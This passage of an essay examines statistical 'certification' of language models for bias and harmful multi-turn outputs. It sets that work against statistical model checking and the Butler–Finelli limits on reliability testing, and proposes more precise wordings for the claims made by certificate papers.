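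Cleanroom depended on the assumptions that test inputs resembled customers' use and that repairs kept improving the program by a steady factor. Contemporaries also objected to other parts of the method. Boris Beizer, a software testing specialist, attacked it in 1997 for stopping programmers from testing their own code.

### Sampling in formal verification

Håkan Younes and Reid Simmons presented a sampling method at a leading conference on formal verification in 2002, and their approach became known as statistical model checking. An ordinary model checker examines every state a system can reach, which becomes impossible for large systems, so Younes and Simmons simulated the system instead. The user writes a property in a formal logic, for example that a queue has at least a 99% chance of not overflowing within an hour. The program repeatedly simulates an hour, checks whether the queue overflowed,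 and stops when it has enough evidence to accept or reject the property.

The user sets limits in advance on the probability of accepting a false property and of rejecting a true one. The user also chooses a narrow band around the 99% threshold in which either answer is acceptable, because distinguishing 98.999% from 99% would take an enormous number of runs.

Specialists in exact methods treated sampling as more than mere testing. In 2004, three of them, Marta Kwiatkowska, Gethin Norman and David Parker, worked with Younes to compare the two approaches. Sampling worked better for very large systems, while exact calculation worked better when the user wanted high precision. Researchers also recognised that sampling struggles with rare events and with choices that follow no known probabilities. An attacker's choice of prompt is one such choice, because it has no probability distribution to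 simulate.

Teodora Baluta, Zheng Leong Chua, Kuldeep Meel and Prateek Saxena applied similar reasoning to neural networks in 2021. Their tool, PROVERO, makes random changes to an input until it can determine whether the share of changes that alter the network's answer is below a chosen threshold. They described this as a test-driven approach with formal guarantees, so the phrase "formal guarantee" has a precedent too. In the bias study, Chaudhary and colleagues cite this work in arguing that certification of language models must be quantitative. Like other averages, PROVERO's result gives no protection against an attacker who searches for a change that alters the answer.

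### What the older methods checked

In statistical model checking, the program can determine with certainty whether a simulated queue overflowed. PROVERO can likewise check whether the network's label changed. A theorem about the sampling therefore applies to the property the user cares about.

In many language model certificates, the theorem covers the judge's verdicts, not the harm or bias that the user cares about. In the Lumos language, Chaudhary and colleagues treat the judge as an external tool that returns a number, and their formal rules describe only what happens to that number.

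This objection does not apply to every certificate. The reading-comprehension study uses a rule to mark multiple-choice answers against a known key, which is close to what Younes and Simmons did. Certifiers also have one advantage, which is that they run the language model itself. Younes and Simmons simulated a mathematical model of a system, so their conclusions depended on how accurate that model was.

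*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* acknowledges the problem of judges by making each certificate explicitly conditional on the models or people that supplied its inputs. For example, one kind of certificate measures how much an answer changes when another model rewords the question. If the rewording is bad, the calculation can be correct and the certificate still "materially misleading". The paper uses the word "certificate" only for statements about individual outputs. It also reports success rates, some with exact intervals, which it calls confidence intervals.

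### Failures too rare to find by testing

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA set out the limits of statistical testing in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Aviation regulators want the most critical functions of an aircraft to fail no more than about once in a billion hours. If a program fails at a constant rate of p per hour, the probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−pt). To conclude with 99% confidence that the rate is below p, a tester needs

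t = ln(100) / p

hours without a failure. For one failure in a billion hours, that is 4.6 billion hours, or about 525,000 years. A thousand copies running at once would still need more than 500 years. Butler and Finelli also examined formulas that extrapolate from a program's past improvement, as Cleanroom's does, and concluded that these do not remove the need for such long tests.

The same arithmetic applies to chatbots. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one conversation in ten million ends in a catastrophic answer, a developer needs about 30 million random conversations with no catastrophic answers. The published certificates used 50 to 250 samples.

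Small samples are much better at showing that failures are common than that they are rare. Fifty conversations were enough for Wang and colleagues to put DeepSeek-R1's failure rate on some goals above 70%. So "certified risk" is a reasonable description of their main result, but calling a model "certified safe from catastrophic risk" would require a sample hundreds of thousands of times larger.

### What the papers promise and what they measure

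In the introduction to their bias study, Chaudhary and colleagues criticise benchmarking as "empirical estimation" and offer certification "with formal guarantees" as an alternative. They later define a certificate as "an evaluation/estimation of the specified probability". This definition is accurate, but it supports the critics' view that certification is also a form of estimation.

Their use of "any" varies too. They ask how likely unbiased answers are "for any counterfactual prompt set", meaning any set of prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention, but elsewhere they write "any random counterfactual prompt set in the distribution". The interval supports only the second wording.

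In the Lumos paper, Chaudhary and colleagues call statistical certification "the only known formal method", as far as they know, for certifying systems built on language models. But their own privacy experiment uses BEAVER, which is clearly a formal method and proves bounds on a model's answers to a single prompt. Their claim would be right if it were limited to large distributions of prompts, which no known proof method covers. They also say that sampling gives "the strongest attainable guarantees" in real deployments. This is plausible for models that outsiders can reach only through an online service, but BEAVER gives a stronger guarantee for an open model and a short answer.

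Wang and colleagues are more careful with "formal". They mostly apply it to the specification, which is fair, and call the guarantees "statistical". However, they write that they bound the probability of catastrophic output "across all possible sequences", when the bound applies only to the average over those sequences. The abstract on the conference record has "principled Certification framework", while the February 2026 version has "statistical" before "Certification".

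The word "certified" is also a problem, because in ordinary speech a certified electrician or organic farm has met a standard. The certificates in these studies don't require a model to meet any standard, and every model tested receives them. DeepSeek-R1, the worst model in the conversation study, has as many certificates as the best.

Other researchers do use the word for passing a threshold. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tests rules that decide when a model should decline to answer. A rule is certified if upper limits from the exact method stay below two maximum error rates, one for questions that have no answer and one for questions the model would get wrong. With the small model Gemma 2 2B, one rule let through none of 41 unanswerable questions and 6 of 22 that the model got wrong. The upper limit on the second rate was 47%, below the maximum of 50%, so the rule passed. Here "certified"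 means what most people would expect, but they would still need to know how lenient the standard was.

### Amazon's Nova 2 report

As evidence that statistical certification is useful, Chaudhary and colleagues write that "major industry players" have already adopted it for evaluation. They cite one company, Amazon, and its December 2025 report on the Nova 2 models.

The report covers certification in one sentence, under the heading "Benchmark Evaluations". Amazon writes that it built "various benchmarks with partners", such as D-REX, a test of dangerous reasoning, and the conversation framework, which it calls "a novel, principled Certification framework". The next sentence reports "strong performance" by the Nova models. The section gives no interval from this framework for any Nova 2 model, and no sampler, number of draws or confidence level.

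This is weak evidence of adoption, since three Amazon researchers helped to develop the framework. It suggests that people at a large developer regard certification as a kind of benchmark, as the critics do. It also shows how the word can spread without the statistics, because a customer who reads the report learns that Amazon used a certification framework and that the models did well, but not what failure rate the test allowed for. Amazon's reference list gives the paper another title, *Quantifying risks in multi-turn conversation with large language models*, which would have described the work accurately to such a customer.

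### Certificates in law

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Natan Levy and Gadi Perl propose using statistical certificates as evidence of compliance with the European Union's AI Act. A public authority would first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions the test must cover. The developer would then sample the system's behaviour, and the system would earn a certificate only if the upper bound on its failure rate was within the limit. Levy and Perl also suggest that courts might eventually recognise a certified rate as a benchmark.

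Levy and Perl's scheme is closer to the everyday meaning of certification than anything in the language model papers, because it includes a public standard that a system can fail. They promise a "definitive, auditable upper bound" on the true failure rate, but they report no measured failure rate for their example, an automatic emergency brake that may fail once in a billion hours.

Their method has two stages. A tool called RoMA makes many random changes to an image and records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer each time. It fits a bell curve to these numbers and uses the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would win. A second tool, gRoMA, averages the results over many images and adds a safety margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any independent numbers between 0 and 1. At 99% confidence, the margin for n images is

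√(ln(100) / 2n)

Shrinking the margin to one in a billion would take about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, or 73 years of computing at a billion images per second. Levy and Perl don't give this figure, though they point out that developers can calculate the sample size in advance. With plain pass/fail draws and the exact interval, 4.6 billion images without a failure would be enough.

Even that would bound the failure rate per image, but the limit is per hour. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour, so if every misread image counted as a failure, the hourly failure rate could be about 100,000 times the rate per image.

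The bell curve is another weak point. A failure rate of one in a billion lies six standard deviations from the centre of the curve, and a sample of a thousand seldom contains anything much beyond three, so it cannot show whether the curve fits that far out. Levy and Perl cite a study in which RoMA's estimates came within 1% of exact counts on small aircraft networks. That is impressive for a failure rate of 5%, but an error of one percentage point is ten million times the limit for the brake.

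Levy and Perl acknowledge many of the limitations. They say that the bell curve often fits badly when the tester adds typing errors to a language model's prompts, and that a regulator could not then rely on the formal guarantee. They also accept that random sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, "falsely certifying an unsafe system", which is the same fault for which they reject benchmarks. But these warnings come late in the paper, and the word "definitive" appears in the abstract.

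"Certified" has a different meaning in aviation, their model for the scheme. DO-178, the standard for aircraft software, requires a traceable process of development and testing, but not a measured failure rate. This fits Butler and Finelli's conclusion that nobody could measure a low enough rate.

### How readers understand the words

In a 2025 position paper on certified robustness, Cullen and colleagues give the most developed argument that such language does harm. They mainly discuss classifiers with a proven radius, inside which no change to the input can alter the label. The radius is the distance to the nearest input with a different label, but researchers often present it as the distance to the nearest attack. The original label may be wrong, and an attacker may even have altered the input before certification. They imagine a classifier that gives every input the same label with the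 same confidence. It would earn a certificate for every input and be wrong most of the time, much like the program that always answers "yes" to the driving questions.

They fear that a company with a "guaranteed" model will neglect its other defences, and call the likely result "security theater". They answer the objection that partial protection is better than none by arguing that marketing certificates as proof creates a false sense of security that can outweigh the benefit. They also answer the objection that certificates are currently meant for specialists, saying that other people in a company will read them too and may overestimate them.

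The argument also applies to language model certificates, and in one respect it is stronger there, because a pass rate describes only an average, whereas a robustness certificate covers every input within its radius. But the argument depends on what users probably think, and Cullen and colleagues cite no survey of people who rely on certified models, though they call for research on the question.

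The closest evidence comes from differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to data so that published results reveal little about any one person. Companies advertise it as a mathematical guarantee, but its strength depends on a setting they may not disclose. Rachel Cummings, Gabriel Kaptchuk and Elissa Redmiles found in 2021 that existing descriptions of the technique gave people haphazard and sometimes misleading expectations. In surveys published in 2022, Mary Anne Smart, Dhruv Sood and Kristen Vaccaro tested whether explanations that hid the important settings persuaded people to share more data. The explanations had little effect, and most people had decided whether to share before they read about the protection. People may therefore misunderstand a guarantee without acting on the misunderstanding.

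Calling a language model "certified" could plausibly mislead readers, but nobody has measured whether it does. Researchers could test this with an inexpensive survey. They could show the same result, 50 passes out of 50, to three groups of purchasing managers or regulators, describing it to the first group as "certified with formal guarantees", to the second as "statistically certified at 95% confidence", and to the third as a benchmark score with an error bar. They could then ask each group how many of the next thousand random prompts might fail, and whether one particular prompt could fail every time.

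### The defenders' reply and some better wordings

Defenders can reply that Chaudhary and colleagues hide nothing. In the abstract of the bias study, they promise "high-confidence bounds", and in the body they say that their results are average-case and depend on the number of samples and the confidence level that the user chooses. A specialist who reads the paper will understand what it offers, and specialists had already used "formal guarantees" for sampled results.

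This is a good answer to any charge of dishonesty, but it does not help people who never see the paper. Adams (2024), in the University of Illinois news story *Keeping chatbots free of biases*, told general readers that Singh's lab works on systems "with formal guarantees about their behavior and safety". The bias framework measures bias but does not remove any. Dropping the phrase would also lose nothing for specialists, since "95% confidence" already covers everything that the coverage theorem guarantees.

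More precise wordings are available for each of the disputed claims.

| Published wording | A wording that both sides could accept |
|---|---|
| Certifying models "with formal guarantees" (bias study) | Statistically certifying models, at 95% confidence for each certificate |
| Unbiased answers "for any counterfactual prompt set" (bias study) | Answers that the detector marks as unbiased, for a set of prompts drawn at random from the stated distribution |
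| Certified lower bounds "as high as 70%" (conversation study) | For half of the 40 cybercrime goals, GPT-4o would mark at least 72% of conversations from one sampler as harmful, at 95% confidence for each goal |
| "The only known formal method" (Lumos) | Sampling is the only known way to bound a pass rate over a prompt distribution too large to test in full |
| A "definitive, auditable upper bound" (regulatory proposal) | An upper bound at a stated confidence level, valid if the scores follow a bell curve |

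Certificate makers have already partly done this by replacing "formally certifying" with "statistically certifying" in their abstract for Lumos. They could also keep "formal" for the specification, since critics have no reason to deny that a Lumos program, apart from the external tools it calls, is formal.

Calling a model only "certified" is harder to defend, because the word leaves out the rate, which a buyer needs to tell a certificate of 0.93 from one of 0.22.
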